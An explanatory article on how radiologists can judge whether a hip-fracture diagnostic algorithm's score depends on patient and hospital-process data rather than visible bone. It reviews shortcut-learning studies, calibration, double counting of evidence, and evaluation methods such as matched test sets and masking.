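# How radiologists should weigh a diagnostic algorithm that may rely on patient and process data

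## What a diagnostic score is and how other data get into it

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) software analyses a medical image and gives the clinician a finding or a score. The score is the tool's output for one patient, either a probability that disease is present or a flag such as "yes", "no" or "doubt". Hospitals already use such tools to look for fractures on ordinary X-rays. But software can also infer the patient's age or the make of the scanner from an X-ray, and the score may depend on these as well as on the appearance of the bone.

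Suppose an 84-year-old woman has fallen at home and cannot put weight on her left leg. The radiologist studies the X-ray of her hip and sees no fracture. The tool marks it as positive, with a confidence above 90%.

The tool could well be right. Between 2 and 10% of hip fractures may not show clearly on the first X-rays, according to *Investigation of Occult Hip Fractures*. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool, BoneView, on 197 X-rays of hips in which the bone had cracked without shifting. The hospital's radiology reports had missed 15 of these fractures. BoneView missed two, and it raised one false alarm among 197 X-rays without a fracture. These results are a good reason to look at the hip again, although the patients with fractures were on average five years older than the others,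 so age may have helped BoneView tell them apart.

The radiologist cannot know what a score is based on, because different features of the image can produce the same number. The tool may have detected a faint break in the femoral neck. It may instead have picked up thin bone and a slight build, which go with old age and a high risk of fracture, in which case the score repeats something the radiologist knew before opening the image. Or it may have picked up traces of the emergency department's scanner, which is used for most patients with fractures.

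### How a classifier learns

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. An image classifier is a long formula, with a very large number of adjustable settings, that turns this grid into a number between 0 and 1. Developers collect images and label each one "fracture" or "no fracture". They run the images through the formula, and when an output is far from the label, the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly to bring it closer. After many rounds, the formula gives high numbers to images labeled "fracture".

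This procedure checks only whether the output matches the label and makes no reference to bones, so any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label can end up in the formula. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease is a shortcut.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the effect with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position and ignored shape. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in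 training, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the feature people had in mind.

Developers usually test a finished model on data they held back from training, but this test does not reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut. For example, BoneView's developers gathered 500,000 patient X-rays from 22 radiology departments and split them at random, with 80% for training, 5% for validation and 15% for internal testing. With a random split, any shortcut in the training images also appears in the test images and works just as well there.

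Developers usually report the result of such a test as an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Given 100 random pairs of one broken hip and one sound hip, a model with an AUC of 0.78 would score the broken hip higher in about 78 pairs, but the AUC doesn't show how the model did it.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large image model that others have trained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that these models need fewer images and perform better overall, but finds that they do not solve shortcut learning.

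### Three routes into the score

Patient variables describe the patient, such as age, sex, body mass index, pain or a recent fall. Process variables describe how care was delivered, such as the department, the scanner, the priority of the order, the day of the week, and the wait between order and image. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) sorted the records of a New York hospital system into these two groups in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

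Developers can supply such variables openly. A model that takes the image together with recorded patient or process data is called a multimodal model. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes one that predicts surgery, rather than a diagnosis, from knee X-rays combined with age, sex, race, body mass index, a pain score and family history. Users can read the list of inputs to such a model, but the list doesn't show what patient information the image itself contains. For example, an image may reveal the patient's age even when age is also entered separately.

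The second route is the pixels themselves. A model given only the image can still pick up information about the patient and their care. Body size and sex show on an X-ray, and so do pacemakers, tubes and drains, which *RoentMod* (2025) describes as often easier to identify than the disease they accompany. *Reading Race* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for recognising a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports 0.70 for telling whether a patient was on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. That model concentrated on bone edges and joints, so it was probably estimating age and using it as a stand-in for insurance status.

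Process variables leave traces too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues' account of the study, the model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff lay beside the patient and that is visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction. Blocking one such trace may not help much. Dartmouth Health reports that when its researchers tried to remove these influences in their work on knee X-rays, the models mostly picked up other hidden patterns, and that a model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

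A model does not necessarily rely on all the information it could recover from an image. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point and cites a supporting experiment on tissue slides. A researcher removed most of the information identifying the hospital from a model's internal features. The AUC for recognising the hospital dropped from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease prediction had hardly relied on the hospital information, even though the features contained it. Showing reliance requires a further test, such as evaluating the model on a matched test set, in which diseased and healthy patients have similar patient or process variables. Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture model did no better than chance on such a set.

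Labels are the third route, and the easiest to overlook. Few developers can pay specialists to label hundreds of thousands of images afresh, so many take the labels from existing radiology reports. The people who wrote those reports knew the patient's history and had often seen earlier images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from reports with labels from images on 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing any report or record, and another radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the images. In 49 studies, fluid in the lungs (oedema) was labelled as present from the report but not from the image. The same happened with fluid around the lungs in 65 studies. This was partly because report writers who had seen an earlier image described a finding as "decreased" or "nearly resolved" when the current image alone no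 longer showed enough to diagnose it.

Labels also go wrong in the other direction. In 101 of the 500 studies the image readers saw an enlarged heart and the report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have one film after another, radiologists often do not mention a large heart unless something has changed. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) traces most of the mismatch in its own 1,000 chest X-rays to findings of this sort, which call for no action and so drop out of the report. (Not every mismatch has a clinical cause. The largest one in Jain and colleagues' data probably came from the labelling instructions.)

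An image-only model can still learn to use patient and process data if they influenced the training labels and left traces in the images. If the label "oedema" partly records what the doctor already knew, training rewards the model for using any visible trace of that knowledge, such as a drain or the look of a bedside film. Likewise, if the label "normal heart" partly records that the patient was in intensive care, the model predicts the label better by recognising signs of intensive care.

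### Legitimate information in the wrong place

Some of this information is legitimate diagnostic evidence. Older people and people of low body weight break their hips more often, and a doctor who ignored that would be a worse doctor. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) trained text classifiers on discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays to predict the findings on a later chest X-ray, without access to the image. The AUC was 0.75 for oedema and 0.71 for a collapsed lung, but only 0.59 for pneumonia. Some of the predictive words made medical sense, such as "clavicle" and "rib" for a later fracture.

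Patient variables are usually relevant, but the radiologist may count them twice. The same facts are in the request form, and the score may also include them without any indication.

Process variables are a more mixed case. The choice of scanner does not cause a hip fracture, but an urgent order reflects a colleague's suspicion, which is usually well founded. A score that rises with urgency therefore contains real, though second-hand, information about the patient. That information is reliable only as long as the hospital keeps routing its urgent patients the same way.

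### From a score to a probability

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the disease is present. Of 100 patients who get a score of 80%, about 80 should have the disease. The confidence levels inside commercial tools are not necessarily calibrated. Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, tested Milvue SmartUrgences on emergency patients aged 60 and over. The tool answers YES when its internal confidence exceeds 90%, but 186 of the 226 patients with a YES (82%) had a hip fracture. The same flag can also mean different things in different products. Milvue's DOUBT begins at a confidence of 10% and BoneView's at 50%, so a confidence of 30% counts as doubtful in Milvue and negative in BoneView.

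A well-calibrated model can still rely on shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* explains that where a shortcut exists, the disease is much more common in one group of images than in another, and a well-calibrated model has to reflect that difference. For example, if fractures are four times as common in images from the emergency scanner, well-calibrated scores will on average be higher for those images.

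Pre-test probability is the probability of disease before the result in question is considered. It depends on what has already happened to the patient. In Christensen and colleagues' main analysis, 39% of patients had a hip fracture. *Patients with Clinically Suspected but Unproven Hip Fractures, Who Require Cross-Sectional Imaging* covers people more like the 84-year-old woman, whose doctors ordered a second scan because they still suspected a hidden fracture. Of 126 such scans, 34 (27%) were positive.

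The likelihood ratio describes how far a result should move that probability. It is how many times more common the result is in people with the disease than in people without it. Milvue answered YES for 186 of 191 patients with a fracture (97.4%) and for 40 of 296 without one (13.5%), a ratio of about 7.2. Multiplying the pre-test odds by this ratio gives the odds after the result. A pre-test probability of 27% is odds of 34 to 92, so a YES raises the odds to about 245 to 92, or a probability of 73%.

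The 73% may be too high for two reasons. First, the ratio comes from all patients, including those with obvious fractures. Among the 31 patients who went on to an MRI scan, the tool had answered YES for three of the five with a fracture and five of the 26 without. That gives a ratio of about 3, which would put the woman's probability near 54%, although five fractures are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably. Second, multiplying by the ratio treats the score as new evidence. If the score partly reflects her age and her fall, which are already included in the 27%, the result will be too high.

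### Deciding alone and advising

How much this matters depends on who makes the decision. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous tool, like those proposed for retinal screening, can benefit from using patient and process variables, and they think it doesn't matter whether anyone knows it uses them. That seems right for age or body weight, but it does matter for process variables, because a tool that relies on scanner differences can fail without warning when the hospital buys a new scanner.

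A tool that advises a person differs from one that decides alone, because the person may already have the information the tool uses. A tool that had learned only to estimate age from the skeleton and return the fracture rate for that age would have an AUC well above 0.5, and it would do better than chance if it decided alone. It would be useless to a radiologist who has the date of birth, and harmful if the radiologist mistook its output for a second opinion on the bone.

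Real tools presumably lie somewhere between this one and one that uses only visible signs of fracture. The overlap is the part of the score's information that the radiologist already has, and treating it as independent evidence counts it twice. Wang and colleagues therefore tie a model's clinical value in part to its use of direct visual signs rather than context the clinician already knows. AUC does not measure the overlap, because it evaluates the tool working alone. A developer who raises the AUC by letting the tool use more of the patient's background may make it more accurate on its own but more likely to mislead a radiologist who consults it.

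Until someone measures how much the tool's information overlaps with the radiologist's own, the radiologist has to guess. If the guess is too low, the radiologist gives the tool's output too much weight, which researchers call automation bias. A guess that is too high leads to automation neglect, where the output gets too little weight, and the 84-year-old woman may be sent home with a broken hip that the tool had detected.

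## The hip fracture study that exposed the problem

The concern that a score may repeat what the radiologist already knows comes in large part from the hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues. Their image-only model detected fractures moderately well, but not on a fully matched test set. They also simulated a clinician who combines the score with the patient's records without knowing that the two overlap. The simulated clinician's performance suffered less than one might expect, although AUC, the measure they used, may have hidden the more serious part of the damage.

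### What the model recovered from the X-rays

The study began with 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, taken on 12 scanners during routine care at Mount Sinai Health System in New York between 2008 and 2016. Only 779, about 3%, had a fracture label. The researchers dropped 45 images and divided the rest into a training set of 17,587, with 572 fractures, and a test set of 5,970, with 207 fractures. No patient appeared in both sets.

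To save time, the researchers used Inception-v3, a network that others had trained on everyday photographs, instead of training a full network on these X-rays. They shrank every X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels to fit it. The network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, each recording how strongly some visual pattern was present. The researchers then reduced these to ten numbers, which kept 68% of the variation, using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combinations of numbers that vary most across a set of images. Finally, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) turned the ten numbers into a fracture score, and this was the only step that used the fracture labels.

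The researchers used the same method to predict 19 other variables from the pixels. Five were patient variables, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 were process variables, such as the technician and several waiting times. The researchers included the time and date because Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) had found that the timing of a laboratory test often predicted death better than its result did.

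For this exercise, each variable had only two values, such as age above or below the median, or one of the two most common scanner models. The model predicted all 19 better than chance. It told the two scanners apart with an AUC of 1.00 and the manufacturers with 0.98. It recognised priority orders about as well as fractures, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78. It also predicted, better than chance, how long an image would wait for its final reading, which had not yet happened when the technician took the X-ray. Presumably it could identify the department from the image, and therefore the usual wait.

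Fifteen of these 19 variables also had a statistically significant association with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four did on at least one scanner. A model given only the process data reached an AUC of 0.89 for fracture, compared with 0.78 for the image-only model. Adding the image to the process data brought no improvement. Later researchers have used similar checks. For example, *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) trains models only on recorded facts such as sex or bone type, to find out how well these predict the fracture class.

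### Taking the clues away

To find out whether the fracture score depended on these variables, the researchers left the model alone and changed the test set.

The researchers kept all 207 fracture images and, taking them one at a time, matched each with the most similar remaining image without a fracture. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, so that variables as different as age and scanner make can be combined. This gave a test set of about 400 images, half of them with fractures, in which the patient's background was little help in predicting the diagnosis. They built one such set by matching on age and sex, another on all five patient variables, and a third on patient and process variables together. They also built a baseline set with randomly chosen images to check whether shrinking the test set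 alone changed the result.

| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC | Fractures flagged | Images without a fracture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (full test set) | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

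The percentages come from the preprint, in which Badgeley and colleagues reported the errors at the best threshold for each test set. These percentages help explain the fall in AUC. Every row contains the same 207 fracture images with the same scores, and the thresholds hardly differed, so the share of fractures flagged stays at about three quarters. The patients without fractures differ from row to row, and when they resembled the fracture patients in age, build, symptoms and care, the model flagged 63% of them.

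Matching doesn't change which hips are broken, so a model that detected broken bone would have passed this test. The researchers therefore concluded that their model had predicted fractures indirectly, through the variables associated with them. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have a slight ability to detect fractures. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, since the 411 images came from only 186 patients. The matching was also imperfect, because the researchers had to fill in some missing data. But imperfect matching would let some of those variables still help predict fractures, which would tend to raise the AUC, so it can't explain a result near 0.5.

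Matching on age and sex raised the average age in the test set from 67 to 75 but barely changed the AUC. For example, a fracture patient might be an 84-year-old woman who arrived by ambulance after a fall. Her match is a woman of about the same age who may have come to an outpatient clinic after years of hip pain and had her X-ray on the clinic's scanner. The two images still carry different traces of how the hospital handled each woman, and the model can still rank them correctly. A developer who checked only age and sex would have seen an AUC of 0.76 and found nothing wrong. Many developers could not have checked more, because the largest public collections of X-rays at the time left out scanner details and process variables.

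The drop to 0.67 is harder to interpret. It came when the researchers added body mass index, pain and recent falls to the matching, but it can't be attributed to patient variables alone, because symptoms help determine where a hospital sends a patient. Once the researchers had matched on symptoms, the odds of fracture were equal on the two most used scanners, so the scanner lost some of its predictive value at the same step. We can't tell from the results how much of the score came from the patient and how much from the process.

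### A model that passed the same test

The researchers repeated the matching on a model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) had described this model in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, and two members of the Adelaide team also worked on the New York study. The Adelaide model had an AUC of 0.99 on both a random selection of test images and the fully matched set.

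This was an easier test, because the Adelaide data contained fewer variables to match on. A later validation of the model, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* by Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), notes that the dataset did not record the exact scanner models. An unrecorded shortcut could therefore have remained after matching, but it is unlikely to account for much of the performance. All the process data in New York together gave an AUC of only 0.89, and an AUC of 0.99 requires something that separates broken from intact hips almost perfectly. The Adelaide test images also came entirely from the emergency department, so the model could not use the department as a clue. Age can't explain the performance either, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found AUCs between 0.988 and 1.000 within each of four age groups.

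The two models differed in almost every respect, starting with the image. Gale and colleagues trained a small network to find the femoral neck and gave the classifier only that region, at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The New York model received the whole X-ray at 299 × 299, less than a tenth as many pixels for a larger area, and shrinking the image that much may erase a fine crack. Cropping also removes the edges of the film, where hospital markers tend to be, but it can't remove thin bone or scanner effects that span the whole image. *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019) also locates the hip automatically before classifying it and reports an accuracy of 93.8%, but readers can't tell from that figure what the classifier relied on.

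The Adelaide model was also trained on far more fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count 4,861 in the images used to develop it, about eight and a half times the 572 in New York. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that having so few fractures may have contributed to their model's dependence on patient and process data. When there are few examples of a subtle and varied sign, a model can learn a strong association with the scanner much more easily than the sign itself.

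The labels were better in Adelaide as well. Gale and colleagues combined surgical records with radiology reports to produce labels that were about 95% accurate. They trained a model on these labels, and a radiologist reviewed the cases where the model predicted a fracture but the label was negative. After several rounds and 3,371 reviewed cases, the test set labels were more than 99.9% accurate. In New York, a language-processing program extracted the labels from the reports without this review. It labeled an X-ray positive if the report mentioned a fracture anywhere in the image, and negative if the report mentioned none. The reports also drew on other images and the patient's history, so some X-rays may have been labeled as fractures without showing one.

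No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but Gale and colleagues found that their network beat pretrained networks, which required smaller images, by only 0.035 in AUC. If the effect was similar in New York, low resolution and pretrained features explain only a small part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.99.

The ten-number summary may have mattered more. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most between images, and in New York that was the scanner. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. A thin line across the femoral neck changes few pixels and adds little to the overall variation, so much of the evidence for it was probably lost before the logistic regression. The researchers made these simplifications because they needed to train and compare many models and were not trying to build the best one. But the design made it hard for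 the model to detect fractures directly and easy for it to use the scanner.

The New York result therefore shows that an image-only model can reach a respectable AUC with almost no ability to detect the disease. It does not estimate how many commercial tools behave this way. Researchers still treat the risk as current. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts.

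Passing the matching test did not make the Adelaide model ready for use elsewhere either. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran it on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures, and the AUC remained high at 0.980. But at the threshold they had chosen in Adelaide, 0.62, the model detected 75.0% of fractures, down from 95.5%, which they considered clinically unusable. They had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to detect more than 95% again. The model still ranked patients well at Stanford, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. In a separate check on Adelaide images, the model misclassified three of the six hips with abnormal bone, for example from Paget's disease, compared with 2.5% of all hips.

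### The simulated clinician

The other experiment in the New York study tested what happens when someone combines an image score with the patient's records without knowing that the score already reflects them. Badgeley and colleagues used a Naive Bayes model to stand in for this person. Naive Bayes treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others, given whether the patient has a fracture. In effect, it multiplies the likelihood ratios without adjusting for overlap.

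For comparison, they trained a joint model on both the image features and the recorded data, so it could learn how the sources overlap and give less weight to information that appeared in both. The table gives the AUC of each approach on the full test set.

| Recorded data available | Recorded data alone | Naive Bayes with the image score | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
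| Patient and process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Ignoring the overlap lowered performance by 0.02 in one case and 0.01 in the other. Both drops were statistically significant, but the simulated clinician still did better with the score than without it and got most of the joint model's improvement. At the thresholds in the preprint, patient data alone found 171 of the 207 fractures, with 2,196 false alarms. The Naive Bayes combination found 160 with 999 false alarms, and the joint model found 161 with 966. These figures make it hard to justify telling a clinician to ignore the score merely because it overlaps with the records.

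However, the image-only model had shown almost no ability to detect fractures themselves, so it probably added process information to the patient data, and that information loses its value when the hospital changes its routine. The gain in the second row may also look larger than it was, because process variables alone had an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.87 for patient and process variables together. The simulated clinician improved on 0.89 by only about 0.01.

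AUC also may not reveal double counting, which can badly distort the probabilities while leaving the ranking of patients intact. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and one patient's history has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise from 3:97 to 15:97, a probability of about 13%. Now suppose the image score only repeats the history. A clinician who takes it for new evidence multiplies by 5 again and gets 75:97, or about 44%. If the clinician makes the same mistake with every patient, squaring each likelihood ratio, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same. But a patient with a 13% risk now appears to have a 44% risk, and someone may order a scan or an operation on that basis.

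In practice the overlap varies between patients and pieces of evidence. Facts that appear in both sources then get too much weight compared with those that appear in only one, which changes the ranking a little. The losses of 0.01 and 0.02 measure the harm to the ranking but not the exaggeration of the probabilities.

Naive Bayes is known for such exaggeration. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting good probabilities with supervised learning*, compared several kinds of model and found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 because of its unrealistic independence assumptions. Bennett had described the same effect for text in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*. As a document gets longer, the model's estimates become extreme too quickly because it counts each added word as new information, even when the word repeats what earlier ones conveyed.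 The same problem arises when the model combines a patient's record with an image score that already reflects that record.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein blood clots. All had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one clearly overestimated the risk in part of its range and another underestimated it. The review *Calibration* adds that researchers check calibration far less often than they check how well a model separates patients with and without the disease. Software developers can correct overconfidence afterwards. For instance, *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits a correction curve to the output of its Naive Bayes model. A radiologist who weighs the evidence mentally has no such curve and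 would need regular feedback on how often patients judged to be at 40% risk turned out to have a fracture.

The simulated clinician also had one advantage over a real one and one disadvantage. The Naive Bayes model had learned from the training data how strongly each image score indicated a fracture, which a radiologist with a new tool usually doesn't know. But it didn't examine the X-ray, as a radiologist does. It combined the score with the records alone, so the experiment includes no human reading that could correct the score or overlap with it. Badgeley and colleagues tested no human readers and offer the simulation as their opinion of how a clinician might use an image model. Only experiments with radiologists can show whether they treat a score as independent evidence, discount it, or ignore it.

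## Testing what a score depends on

Matched test sets showed a dependence in the New York model that its AUC of 0.78 did not reveal. Before relying on a tool, a hospital can run a smaller version of the same test and several others. Some need only the tool's scores and the patients' records. Others require running the tool on altered images or examining the model's internals, which the vendor may not allow.

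Each test detects some kinds of dependence and misses others. Testing the tool at a second hospital, for example, can expose reliance on which scanner was used, but it will rarely expose reliance on age, because older people break their hips more often everywhere.

### Predicting the variables from the image

An evaluator can first find out which variables the tool could be using by training a new model to predict each one from the pixels. Badgeley and colleagues did this for the scanner, the order priority and 17 other variables. The training requires a large set of images with the variables recorded for each patient.

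An evaluator with access to the tool's model can check whether its internal features contain information such as which scanner was used. The evaluator freezes the network, removes the final layer that turns those features into a score, and trains a new one to predict the scanner from the same features.

Radiologists can't test by eye what a score depends on. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and the model's features predicted patients' sex, age and race more reliably than the radiologists did.

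If the frozen features can't predict a variable at all, the score is unlikely to depend on it. A high AUC is much harder to interpret, and it is a concern when the variable is also associated with the disease.

### Why a model may not use what it encodes

*Reading Race* applied the frozen-network test to models trained to detect disease and found that their features also predicted race. It concluded that such models were likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) objected that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the final layer may not use the information.

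For example, suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers, a and b. The disease score is a + b, and the difference a − b identifies the scanner. Images with values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, although they came from different scanners. A new final layer can recover the scanner perfectly from these features, yet the scanner has no effect on the score. Glocker and colleagues compare the frozen-network test to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

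Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, found a way to test for use. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, with an extra training signal that made the network keep more information about age or less. They then checked whether performance became more uneven across ages as the age information increased. (They use "shortcut" in a narrower sense than usual, for an effect that makes a model less fair without making it much more accurate.)

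The amount of age information in a model's features was a poor guide to how much its performance depended on age. Brown and colleagues compared models whose features all predicted age to within about nine years on average. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age when the training patients with and without fluid had similar ages, and by 47% when there was an 11-year age gap between the two groups.

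The same method found a shortcut through race in a model for detecting enlarged hearts. It found no clear shortcut through age in a skin model that recognised acne, although the model encoded age strongly and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade. So even when a model strongly encodes an attribute and performs very unevenly across it, the encoding may not be the cause.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, which examined 24 patient attributes in six models using 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. For each attribute, they removed the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, retrained the disease classifier and measured how much its AUC fell. The features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered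 the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC the most, by 0.018.

These losses are all small, partly because the researchers retrained the classifier each time, so it could use other signs associated with heart failure. They also did not remove the attributes completely, since a more flexible model could still recover the patient's sex afterwards. The figures are therefore better for ranking the attributes than for judging how heavily an existing score depends on any one of them.

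*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease all encoded age, race and sex, and it presents this encoding as a source of unequal performance. That can be true of some models but not others. Brown and colleagues found one case of each kind, but only because they tested whether a model used the encoded information separately from whether it encoded it.

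Kim and colleagues also found a simple way to choose which variables to test. How strongly a variable was associated with a finding in the hospital's own data explained about half the variation in how much the classifier depended on that variable. A hospital can calculate these associations from its records without using the model. For hip fractures, the first variables to test would probably be a recent fall, the department and the order priority.

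### Matched test sets

Matching is the most useful test for a hospital without access to the model. It needs the score, a reliable final diagnosis and the recorded variables for each patient. As Badgeley and colleagues did, the evaluator builds a matched group and a random group of the same size, then compares the algorithm's AUC in the two groups.

The result is bad if the AUC is well below that of the random group. If the tool gives only a flag, the evaluator can compare the share of healthy patients flagged in each group. In New York this share nearly tripled.

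A test with 50 fractures and 50 matched patients is large enough to distinguish a tool with an AUC of 0.5 from one with an AUC of 0.9, but it will miss a modest loss. At that size, a standard formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.61 around an AUC of 0.5, about twice as wide as the one in New York, where there were 207 fractures.

A modest loss of accuracy is also ambiguous, because healthy patients who resemble fracture patients tend to be old, with thin bones and worn joints, and their X-rays may be harder to read. Radiologists can check this by reading the random and matched sets without the history or the score. If their accuracy falls by as much as the tool's, harder images may explain the loss. If their accuracy holds steady while the tool's drops, the tool probably depends on the matched variables.

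Matching can't rule out the influence of a variable that nobody recorded. It also can't easily show how much each variable contributes to the score when variables are correlated, as symptoms and scanners were in New York.

Evaluations of commercial tools sometimes include a little unintended matching. Christensen and colleagues tested Milvue only on emergency patients aged 60 and over, so distinguishing emergency patients from outpatients couldn't help the tool, and age could help it less than usual. It still found nearly all the fractures with fairly few false alarms. In Salzmann and colleagues' study, BoneView made so few errors that the age difference between the groups can't explain its performance. Both results suggest that these tools detect fractures, but they don't show how much the scanner or a visible sign of frailty adds to the score in a doubtful case.

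### Results by subgroup and by scanner

Subgroup testing uses the same data as matching and is easier to do. The evaluator splits the patients by age, sex, department or scanner and calculates the tool's performance in each group.

The comparison by scanner is especially informative, because a tool can't use the scanner to tell patients apart if they were all imaged on the same one. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays on its emergency scanner, 200 of them with fractures, and 1,000 on its clinic scanner, 20 of them with fractures. A tool that gives every emergency image the same high score and every clinic image the same low score has an AUC of 0.73 across the hospital, but only 0.5 on each scanner. An overall AUC well above the AUC on each scanner is a warning sign that the tool may be relying on which scanner was used.

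AUC alone can hide differences between patient groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues tested a model for detecting fluid around the lungs. The AUC was 0.86 for both Black and White patients, but at the same threshold the model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients. An evaluator should therefore report how many patients with the disease, and how many without it, the tool flags in each group.

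Such a gap doesn't show why the groups differ. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers were more likely to miss disease in under-served groups. Glocker and colleagues pointed out that the groups in such data also differ in age and disease prevalence. Before they resampled their test set to even out these differences, the model wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients who had a finding and 20% of such White patients. Afterwards, it wrongly cleared 20% in both groups. A gap in detecting fluid remained, with the model detecting it in 72% of Black patients who had it and 78% of White patients who did.

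Equal performance across patient groups doesn't prove that a score is independent of patient characteristics either. A tool could rely on thin bone to the same extent in men and women and perform equally well in both.

### Testing at another hospital

An outside test needs images and confirmed diagnoses from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. In the classic demonstration, a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues (2018), a model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The researchers then changed the training data so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other. The model improved on images from the same two institutions, where recognising the source now helped more, but not on images from Indiana.

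In a more extreme case, many early developers of COVID-19 models took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models trained this way looked accurate on held-out images from the same collections but failed at new hospitals.

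A tool can also perform poorly at a new hospital even when its AUC stays the same. The Adelaide hip fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited in 2022 ranked patients well at Stanford but missed a quarter of the fractures at its original threshold. An outside test should therefore measure the tool's errors at the vendor's threshold as well as its AUC.

If an algorithm performs worse at a new hospital, the test doesn't show why, since the patients, scanners and labelling habits may all differ. A good result is also less reassuring if both hospitals send urgent patients to the same type of scanner, because an algorithm that relies on scanner type can then do well at both. If the score repeats the patient's age, it will do so at every hospital, so testing at a new one may not reveal the problem.

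### Masking and cropping

Masking tests whether the relevant part of the image affects the score. The evaluator covers the fracture and runs the tool again, then covers an area of the same size elsewhere. Covering the fracture should lower the score, and covering the other area should hardly change it. Cropping the edges of the film tests for reliance on markers and other objects outside the body. Masking measures the effect of changing the image, whereas a heat map only highlights areas that seem to have influenced the score.

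The hospital needs images on which a radiologist has outlined the finding, and permission to submit altered copies to the tool. It doesn't need access to the model.

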